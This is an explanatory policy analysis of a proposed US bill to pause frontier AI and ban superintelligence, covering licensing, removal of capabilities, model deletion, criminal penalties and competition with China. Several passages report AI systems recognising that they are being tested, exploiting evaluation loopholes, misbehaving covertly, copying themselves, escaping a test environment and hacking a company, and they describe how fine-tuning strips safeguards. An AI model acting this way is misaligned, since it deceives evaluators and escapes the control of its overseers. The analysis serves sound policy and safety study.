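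A more basic problem is that a model may behave well because it has picked up signs that it is being tested, whereas a drug affects a patient's body in the same way whether or not the FDA will read the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes reliable testing before release harder.

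In late January 2026, Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests. However, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, less than two weeks after Apollo first got access.

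Sceptics of licensing can cite this as proof that outside experts with access to a frontier model could not reach a verdict. It also supports the sponsors, because the Department, unlike Apollo, would have the power to delay a release. More time would have allowed more experiments, though perhaps not a confident answer. The July break-in began in a test environment, so testing needs secure containment whether a company or the Department does it.

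Much therefore depends on whether Tamarack or the Department has the burden of proof. If Tamarack must prove that its model is safe, an honest department could hardly ever approve one. If the Department must prove that the model is dangerous, it would block models that fail an obvious test but approve those with hidden problems. The FDA's practice of testing a drug on progressively larger groups suggests a compromise. The Department could refuse any model that showed a listed danger and let developers release the others in stages, first to a few thousand known customers and then to more people as evidence accumulated. Staged release would not work for open models, because the first person to download one could share it with everyone.

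### Start-ups and established companies

Opponents of licensing argue that it protects the companies it is supposed to control. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, made this objection to a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would direct the Energy Department to develop licensing requirements for AI. The think tank said established developers might cope, but predicted that "startups and emerging competitors would fare even worse".

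If each of Tamarack's 200 employees costs $400,000 a year, a six-month wait for approval costs the company $40 million, more than the training run itself. A frontier lab can pay its staff during the wait from sales of its existing models. Paperwork also adds proportionally more to a small company's costs. If an application costs $5 million to prepare, it adds 15% to the cost of Tamarack's run, but less than 1% to a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $700 million at the same prices.

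The established companies' behaviour adds to the suspicion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. He may well have been sincere, but such a rule could still hurt OpenAI's competitors.

Casar replies that no other industry gets to set its own safety limits. The record of other licensed industries is mixed. Small biotechnology companies originate more than half of new drugs despite the FDA's demands, although many sell them to larger companies before the expensive final trials. The nuclear industry has done much worse. Vogtle's third reactor, which opened in 2023, was the first to go from application to operation entirely under the NRC, which had existed since 1975. Cheap natural gas and construction overruns explain much of this, so licensing is only partly to blame.

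A December 2024 congressional bill on extreme AI risks included a statement that new requirements should not "bar new entrants" (text on GovInfo). Such statements have no legal effect by themselves, but the FDA gives small companies practical help by waiving the application fee for their first drug. The Department could do the same and set itself short deadlines for small applicants, who are hurt most by delays.

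Congress could also set stricter requirements for more dangerous systems. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through an earlier proposal from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that would have created a new agency and sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. With tiers, Tamarack might only have to submit a plan and its test results, while a lab training a model twenty times larger would need a charter and full approval.

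Raising the threshold for charters to 10^26 would be simpler, and would exempt Tamarack entirely while still covering the largest training runs. But the Department would then have no power over the release of Tamarack's model, which would use slightly more compute than the original GPT-4, and better methods.

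## Removal of capabilities, destruction of systems and criminal penalties

If the Department refused to approve a dangerous model, the model would still be on its developer's computers. The sponsors therefore want the Department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. In their 3 September summary, Sanders and Casar give "subverting shutdown commands" and "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" as examples of capabilities to remove.

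The word "supervise" suggests that developers would do the technical work while officials watched. This is sensible because developers know their own systems best, but it depends on their cooperation.

### Orders, evidence and hearings

The sponsors' summary contains no procedure for either power, no standard of evidence and no right to a hearing. Press accounts of the 23 September text don't mention any either. If the text also lacks them, general law would supply some of them.

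A developer could probably challenge a removal order in federal court immediately. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple contest an order to restore wetlands on their land without waiting for the agency to fine them. The judge would ask whether the evidence reasonably supported the order, which is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A developer acquitted by a jury could therefore still lose the model. In 1984, the Supreme Court let the government confiscate a man's guns after a jury had acquitted him of dealing in them without a licence.

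The Constitution normally requires a hearing before the government takes someone's property, except in emergencies. The Supreme Court held in 1908 that Chicago could destroy rotten poultry first and let the owner sue afterwards. A model that is breaking into other companies' computers is at least as urgent a threat. But a mistake would be harder to remedy than in the poultry case, because a frontier model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and no court can restore it once every copy is gone.

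Destroying the model would also destroy the main evidence for a criminal trial. Police can keep a sample of seized drugs and burn the rest, but the Department would have to keep the whole model. It could store one encrypted copy offline and split the key with a court until the case ended. If the system really could disempower humanity, the risk of someone stealing that copy might outweigh the value of the trial.

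### Removing an ability

Engineers cannot delete a model's hacking ability as a separate component, because each parameter contributes a little to many abilities. Finding a software flaw to fix it also takes nearly the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. The ability to subvert shutdown poses a different problem, because any model that can edit files can edit a shutdown script. Developers can train away the tendency to do so, but removing the ability would make the model useless for programming.

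The cheapest method is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model keeps the ability, and further training easily undoes the refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Unlearning methods try to go deeper. Li and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, retrained models to minimise this quantity:

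‖h(dangerous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here h is the signals inside the model as it reads a text, and h₀ is the same signals before retraining. The first term pushes the signals for dangerous text towards a random direction, u, scaled by a number c, so that the rest of the model receives something close to noise. The second term keeps the signals for ordinary text as they were, and α sets the weight of this term.

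On four-option multiple-choice questions, the method cut one small model's score from 64% to 31% in hazardous biology and from 44% to 28% in cybersecurity. Guessing would score 25%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues took a model that had undergone unlearning and recovered most of the lost ability by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples. Those examples could hardly have taught it virology from scratch, so most of the ability was still there. Deeb and Roger tested this more directly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and then tested them on the others. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the facts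 left out of the retraining.

Distillation works better than suppression alone. A developer first suppresses the ability in the old model, then trains a new one to imitate its answers. Those answers don't show the ability, so the new model has little chance to learn it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) tested a version of this method on small models and simple language and arithmetic tasks. The resulting models resisted relearning the ability about as well as models retrained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the compute.

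For a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, 60% of that is 3 × 10^26, thirty times the threshold for the pause. So unless Congress wrote an exemption, the Department could order a developer to remove a capability while the pause prohibited the most reliable way to remove it.

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering suits a specialised subject such as virology better than hacking, much of which a model can work out from ordinary programming text.

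Tendencies such as resisting shutdown are harder to check, because models can often recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this accounted for part of the drop.

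Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiments suggest how the Department should judge whether a removal worked. It could give a team of experts the altered model and a fixed budget, and ask them to restore the ability. If they failed, the Department would know that no one with that budget could restore it, though a foreign intelligence service might have a larger budget.

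### Deleting a model

A trained model is a set of files. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about eleven minutes.

A developer destroys a model by overwriting its files or, if they are encrypted, by destroying the key. American regulators have ordered models destroyed before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

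A frontier lab would have far more reason to hide a copy of its model than Everalbum did, because the model could be worth billions of dollars. Labs also keep backups and versions from different points in training, and they run models in several data centers, some of which belong to other companies. Inspectors can check every machine in the lab's records, but they can't prove that nobody has kept a copy on a drive at home. Software can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint.

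Deleting a model achieves almost nothing once its parameters are public. Meta released its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the parameters online for anyone to download. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. Deletion would also leave behind any smaller models distilled from the banned one, along with the code, the data and the knowledge of the people who built it. Those people could train the model again, probably for less than it cost the first time.

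A system might also copy itself. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave two open models access to their own files and told them to make a working copy of themselves. One succeeded in five of ten attempts and the other in nine. The experiment was easier than a real escape because the models didn't have to break out of anything, but the agents in July's incident did get out.

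A hidden copy is less dangerous when it sits on a drive than when it is running. Running the 405-billion-parameter model at full precision takes around a dozen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving it to many users or agents takes far more. The Department would have a better chance of finding those chips than the files. Its power to destroy systems would therefore depend on tracking computing hardware, much as the pause does.

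These measures work best on a system somewhat less capable than a superintelligence. A system that could disempower humanity could presumably also prevent its own deletion, so the Department would have to act earlier, when the evidence was weaker and the owner's objections were more reasonable.

### Which acts could lead to prison

Sanders and Casar's September summary covers breaches of the pause and of the permanent ban in one clause, with a maximum sentence of 20 years for either. Under that wording, a start-up that trained a model using slightly more than 10^25 operations during the pause would face the same maximum as someone who built superintelligence. The bill introduced later that month may treat the two breaches differently, since Cappelletti reports a maximum of 20 years only "in some cases" and does not say which.

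Courts typically impose less than the maximum sentence. Wire fraud also carries up to 20 years in prison, but Elizabeth Holmes, who defrauded investors in the blood-testing company Theranos, received 11 years and three months.

The summary's clause covers anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. The United States has no general federal law against attempting a crime, so Congress has to include attempts in each statute where it wants to punish them. Under this clause, prosecutors could charge a developer whose training run they had stopped at 2 × 10^24 operations, if they could prove that the developer meant to exceed the threshold.

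The word "circumvent" could cover more conduct. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report commits a crime, even if the money was legally earned. A similar rule for AI could cover a lab that divided one training run between two companies. It might also cover distillation, if the lab's purpose was to get around the pause. But nearly every lab would be looking for better methods below the threshold, so a jury would have to distinguish evasion from ordinary research.

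According to Reason, the penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations. In criminal law, a person is reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Recklessness would matter less for the pause, because developers can calculate training compute in advance. But a company might be reckless if it fine-tuned someone else's model without asking how much compute had gone into it.

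Recklessness matters a great deal for the precursor characteristics because developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do. This summer, for example, a mistake in the settings gave one of Meta's models internet access during testing, and the model hacked another company, according to MeriTalk. If nobody at Meta noticed the risk, the mistake was careless but not reckless. If Meta trained a more capable successor now, its managers would know that the successor could probably hack too.

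### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The sponsors describe 20 years as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The United States Code has several such penalties:

| Offence | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon (42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272) | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Helping the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power (18 U.S.C. 832) | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
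| Running a nuclear reactor without a licence (42 U.S.C. 2131 and 2272) | Wilful | Up to 10 years, or up to life with intent to harm the country |
| Breaking the AI bill, according to its sponsors and Reason | Reckless or intentional | Up to 20 years |

The sponsors can point to a real 20-year maximum, but it applies to helping a terrorist power. Building a bomb, which is what most people would understand by their phrase, carries a minimum of 25 years. The bill is therefore more lenient than nuclear law towards the worst offenders, but it is harsher in that it covers recklessness, which none of these nuclear offences does.

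Breaking the pause is closer to running an unlicensed reactor. Both are done without permission that the government may later grant, and the reactor's operator faces half the maximum sentence. A maximum of ten years for breaking the pause and 20 or more for superintelligence offenses would fit the comparison better.

### Dissolving a company

The "corporate death penalty", as MeriTalk explains the term, would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. The charter is the document that creates the company, not the Department's permission to work on advanced AI. In *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, Stoll noted in early September that Sanders's office had not explained how the punishment would work or whether anyone would liquidate the company's assets.

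States create almost all American companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's attorney general can ask a state court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. Congress can't order the attorney general to do so, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not compel state officials to run its programmes.

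Congress can give the job to federal judges instead. RICO, the 1970 law against organised crime, already lets them order the "dissolution or reorganization of any enterprise", provided they protect the rights of innocent people. Federal sentencing guidelines also call for a fine large enough to take all of a company's net assets, up to the legal maximum, if it operated mainly for a criminal purpose or by criminal means. Such a company might still be legally registered in Delaware, but it would have no money, chips or staff.

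A liquidator normally sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. An AI company's most valuable assets include its models, so in an ordinary liquidation the liquidator could sell a banned system to the highest bidder. To prevent this, the law would have to require the liquidator to transfer the models to the Department and sell only the remaining assets. Rivals would still hire the company's researchers and buy its chips.

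It is also unclear how much of a large company the penalty would shut down. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also runs Google Search and YouTube, and a judge would be very reluctant to close those over one training run. If the penalty applied only to the subsidiary that broke the law, large companies would put their riskiest work in small subsidiaries. A sensible statute would apply to a parent company that directed the violation, but let the judge fine it or order the sale of its AI business instead of shutting it down.

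Under the bill, companies "shall be subject to" dissolution, which could mean either that dissolution is automatic or that it is a possible penalty. The difference matters because federal law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. If dissolution is automatic, thousands of employees could lose their jobs because of one reckless team.

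The accounting firm Arthur Andersen won its appeal too late to save its business. A jury convicted it in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. It had to stop auditing public companies that summer, and most of its 85,000 employees worldwide left for other firms. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had not made clear to the jury that it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. A court should at least wait for the appeals to finish before it dissolves an AI company, and stop the company's dangerous work in the meantime.

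### Vagueness and recklessness

The undefined terms that Schlangen criticizes in Reason are also a constitutional problem. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would leave developers to guess what counts as a precursor and let prosecutors choose their targets among companies doing similar work.

The sponsors' best reply comes from *Johnson v. United States*, the same 2015 case that makes the phrase look vulnerable. The Court objected to judges estimating the risk of an imaginary typical crime, but said it did not doubt laws that ask a jury to apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A jury in an AI case would hear about an actual model and what it had done in tests. People already go to prison for hacking, one of the listed traits.

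The Department could make the law clearer by publishing tests and the scores at which a system counts as having a trait. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, with criminal penalties, so an agency can fill in details of this kind. But the Department would not exist when the ban began. Unless Congress delayed the criminal penalties until the Department had published its tests, companies would face the law when it was vaguest and no agency could explain it to them.

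Schlangen also objects to punishing recklessness. Supporters of the bill can answer that a law limited to intentional violations would miss most of the danger, because the main fear is an accident and few people want to build a machine that escapes their control. Congress went further in the Clean Water Act, which punishes even negligent pollution.

However, the Clean Water Act also ties the sentence to the offender's state of mind. A first offence carries up to one year for negligence, three years for a knowing violation and 15 for knowingly putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The AI bill could do the same, with a few years for a reckless breach and 20 for a deliberate one. If the "cases" in Cappelletti's report already follow that pattern, Schlangen's objection is much weaker.

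## Whether the United States should pause, and whether it could do so alone

Penalties this severe only make sense if continuing to develop advanced AI is more dangerous than pausing. The sponsors think it is. Many of their critics also take the dangers of AI seriously but doubt that a pause would reduce them, especially if other countries kept developing it.

### The case for stopping first

Sanders's case for a pause is that if companies keep building while Congress drafts rules, the rules will come too late for the systems they were meant to cover, and some accidents can't be undone. When he introduced the bill, according to Stan, he said that a driver heading for a cliff doesn't just ease up on the gas: "You hit the brakes." Roll Call reported that he told reporters he feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and called it "fairly insane" that the industry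 doesn't know where AI may go next.

In the September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison is fair when it comes to advance permission. A food truck generally needs a health permit before it sells food, while no federal statute requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model.

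Biologists once paused some research until they had agreed on safety rules. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. Seven months later, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety conditions, and most of the work resumed. But the halt was voluntary and covered only a few kinds of experiment, and nobody had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in them.

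Some of the sponsors' evidence supports a different measure from the one they propose. They warn in their press release that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, which could lead to bioweapons. In the best-known case, in September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used the Evo family of models to design viruses that infect bacteria. Even the largest Evo model, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, took only about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a quarter of the bill's threshold. The pause would not cover that model or the protein model ESM3.

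Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Cappelletti. Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer, said in a personal capacity that the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

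A few signatures don't show what most researchers think, though the signers know the technology and took some professional risk. More importantly, both men were talking about superintelligence. Someone could share their fears and still see no reason to stop a company from training an ordinary model slightly above 10^25.

### Lost benefits and milder alternatives

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, rejected the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In its statement (ITIF, 2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He described many of the most dire risks as "speculative" and wanted safety research to proceed alongside development.

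Castro was responding to the one-page summary, which had no compute threshold, and he treated the bill as a ban on future advances in general. The pause would still let people use existing models and let developers build smaller ones, and its main drawback would be delay.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the risk. Suppose better models would prevent one in twenty of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, which is generous, since new drugs would still need years of trials. A two-year delay would cost 6 million lives. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

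6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07%

or about one in 1,400. Scholz would presumably accept that bargain at once. Castro could object that such a large number in the denominator justifies almost any precaution, and that nobody can measure a risk of one in 1,400 for a machine that doesn't exist. He could also object that the pause might not lower the risk at all, which is where China comes in.

His point about safety research also has some merit. Researchers learn how capable models fail by studying them. They are far from understanding existing models, so a pause would leave them plenty to study and time to do it. But the bill separately bans precursor characteristics, and if courts read that ban literally, labs could not even keep models that deceive people or hack, which are the ones safety researchers most need to examine.

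In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI companies, opposes the bill because of its permanent ban. He considers the ban too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind" if America adopts it alone. He also thinks the bill focuses too little on the harm AI is already doing. He does support an AI agency, and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years.

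Marcus prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that would let developers keep building narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more powerful general systems once they had shown "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could control those systems. Work would restart based on evidence about a particular system, whereas the bill's pause ends for everyone when the Department has its staff and rules. The two approaches would have much the same effect in the first months, since Aguirre's independent authority would have to exist before it could approve anything.

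The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also did not endorse the bill. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. The quoted statement includes no details of that approach. Three weeks earlier, Steinhauser had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI, so he may object more to the United States adopting limits alone than to the limits themselves.

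### What the bill would do abroad

The domestic pause would start when the bill became law and end when the Department was ready, whatever other countries did. At the unveiling, Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

Sanders has sometimes implied that his legislation would pause AI development worldwide. In a post on X on 3 September, which Marcus reproduced, he called for an "immediate global PAUSE" and said he was introducing legislation "to do just that". Congress can stop only AI development that American law reaches.

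The bill's foreign policy is aimed at superintelligence rather than the advanced AI systems covered by the pause. Roll Call reports that the Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to work with the State Department to pursue agreements banning superintelligence. The earlier one-page summary from Sanders and Casar also lists coordination with allies and export controls as ways to prevent anyone from developing it "anywhere in the world". Neither account mentions asking other countries to copy the pause.

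A duty to pursue agreements is weak, because the president controls negotiations and could satisfy it with a few meetings. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. For the first months, the State Department would have no Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with.

Export controls can start sooner because the Commerce Department already runs them. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls depend on allies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government's decision not to let it sell them to China matters as much as any American rule. The controls also depend on the president. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much better chip than the ones it could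 sell there before.

A pause in the United States would make these controls more important. American labs would need fewer chips for training. They could use some of the spare chips to serve customers, but Nvidia would look for other buyers.

### The race with China

Opponents of the pause usually argue that China would overtake the United States. ITIF predicts that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does", and that the bill would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. Some Democrats agree, including Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), he wrote of Sanders's plan for data centers that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century".

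Trump's remark at the United Nations about winning superintelligence showed that he sees AI as a race only one country can win. In the same speech, he said that America was leading China "by a lot". That claim slightly helps the sponsors' case, because a country with a long lead can pause briefly and stay ahead.

Two heads of AI companies hold positions between Trump's and Sanders's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March press release from Sanders's office.

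Their position and Trump's correspond to two standard games in game theory. The numbers here are only illustrative, and a higher one is better for the player choosing:

| | The others pause | The others continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

This player likes a shared pause best but fears being the only one to stop. If the others pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q on average and continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above two-thirds. For a player who thinks as Trump does, winning alone is worth 4 and a shared pause only 3. Continuing is then better whatever the others do, so assuring this player that the others will pause doesn't change the choice.

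If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, the bill would give them much of what they asked for. Unlike a voluntary promise, a law that binds every American developer removes the fear that another American company will keep training, though it can't offer the same assurance about Chinese companies.

The sponsors' replies only partly address this. Casar's point that no other industry sets its own safety limits is a good answer to companies that would prefer no binding rules, but it doesn't address what Beijing would do. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI will ultimately take cooperation with China. He points to Ronald Reagan, who "had to sit down with Gorbachev, a communist" and negotiate a nuclear treaty, and says, "I think we can do that again now."

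Reagan is an awkward model for a unilateral pause. The treaty he signed in December 1987 eliminated a class of missiles, but he had started deploying new ones in Europe in 1983 and gave them up only when the Soviet Union gave up its own. Gorbachev did try a unilateral pause in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the Americans to join him. Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

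Going first has also worked. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. But the Soviet Union was falling apart and had its own reasons to secure those weapons, a pressure Xi does not face.

### How long the American lead would last

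Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of about four to 14 months. Late in 2026 they are still some months behind. If American models stood still, the time China needed to catch up would be roughly

catch-up time = American lead ÷ relative speed of Chinese progress

If the United States paused with a seven-month lead, China would catch up in seven months at its usual speed, 14 months at half speed and 28 months at a quarter. A 14-month pause, the fast case in the earlier illustration, would leave China seven months ahead at its usual speed, or level with the United States at half speed. After a five-year pause, China would be well ahead at any of these speeds.

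American models would still improve somewhat during a pause, because labs could keep improving smaller ones. The labs also tend to have better models than they have released, so their real lead may be longer. Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, because Chinese labs learn from American research papers and from American models through distillation. A halt in the United States would therefore leave them less to copy.

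They also depend on American chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took a month in Tennessee would take about 14 months in Inner Mongolia. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

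That gap matters less if the American frontier stops advancing. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a lab with 7% of the compute could match a paused American frontier in about 31 months through better methods alone. This is a low estimate of China's speed, because it compares only two sites and assumes that China gets no more chips. Together with Epoch AI's seven-month figure, it suggests that if the United States paused alone, it would lose its lead between seven months and two and a half years after the pause began.

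A new American rule may push the answer towards the later end. Chinese labs have got around the chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they go into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

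China is working on a replacement for Nvidia's chips. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for frontier training. Still, a long pause would give Huawei time to catch up with Nvidia.

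So the objection is weak against a pause of a few months but strong against one of several years. Because the bill sets no maximum length, its sponsors have to defend a long pause as well as a short one.

Losing the lead is also a different harm from losing control of a machine, and people worried about one often fail to address the other. Those who mainly fear Chinese dominance will count every month China spends catching up as a loss, while those who fear uncontrollable AI in anyone's hands will count the same months as a gain, because nobody is pushing far past today's frontier. Once China has caught up, a pause by the United States alone protects very little unless countries have used the time to reach an agreement.

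### An agreement with Beijing

The bill's unveiling coincided with Xi's state visit to Washington, where the Associated Press expected AI safety to be a central part of his talks with Trump. Sanders urged the two presidents to agree on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

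Events since then don't suggest that Trump and Xi agreed to limit frontier training. Two months after the visit, the United States tightened its chip rules, and in early December Congress was considering stricter ones. A smaller agreement, such as a promise to share information about accidents, would be useful but wouldn't meet the condition Hassabis and Amodei set.

Chinese leaders have accepted at least one limit on AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government could also stop its own developers quickly. It already requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment, and it approved no new video games for about nine months between July 2021 and April 2022. But it may not want to stop AI developers, especially while it believes that China is behind and that Washington is trying to keep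 it there.

Each side would also have to check that the other had stopped. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors outside an American one. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program. Large training runs, like missiles, are easier to monitor, because satellites can see big data centers and inspectors can count chips. Better algorithms, like biological weapons, are easier to hide, so a treaty based on compute could miss them, as could the pause itself.

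### Moving the training abroad

American developers could try to train their models in another country rather than wait for Chinese developers to overtake them. Google is already well placed to do so, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Google owns data centers in Europe and Asia.

Software companies have moved work abroad to avoid American restrictions before. In the 1990s, American law restricted the export of strong encryption, so in 1999 the security company RSA set up an Australian subsidiary, where local programmers built a product it could sell to the rest of the world. But RSA needed only a few programmers, while a frontier lab needs a very large data center. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in its sample of AI supercomputers, so labs would have to build new sites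 or bid for scarce capacity abroad. That would slow them down but not stop them for long, since xAI took 122 days in 2024 to install its first 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis.

Whether the bill would cover such a run depends on wording that neither the press accounts nor the sponsors' one-page summary describes. Courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. If the bill doesn't address work done abroad, a subsidiary that trained a model in Finland with local staff would have a good argument that the pause didn't apply to the run. The argument would be weaker if engineers in California directed the run over the internet, because much of the development would then take place in the United States.

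The clause on precursor characteristics probably reaches further than the pause. According to Reason, it forbids anyone to "fund" a banned system as well as to develop one, while accounts of the pause mention only development. A parent company that paid for a foreign training run from an American bank account would be funding it in the United States.

Congress could close the gap by covering American companies and citizens wherever they work. The export rules of October 2022 similarly barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence, and several suppliers pulled their American staff out within days. The bill would also need to cover imports. If the pause forbids only development, a company could train a model in Ireland during the pause and sell it in the United States.

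Restricting chip exports is another way to discourage labs from relocating. Sanders's March bill on data centers would restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to Congress.wiki. A similar clause in the September bill would make it hard for a lab to equip a new site in a country such as the United Arab Emirates, though the lab could still rent chips already there. But hardly any country has a law comparable to a moratorium, so the restriction would also apply to Britain and Japan, whose help the sponsors want against superintelligence.

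A US pause would be hardest to enforce against foreign developers with no American parent company, such as Mistral in France. The United States could refuse to sell them chips or keep their models off the American market, but it would be imposing these restrictions on allies for continuing work that was legal in their own countries.
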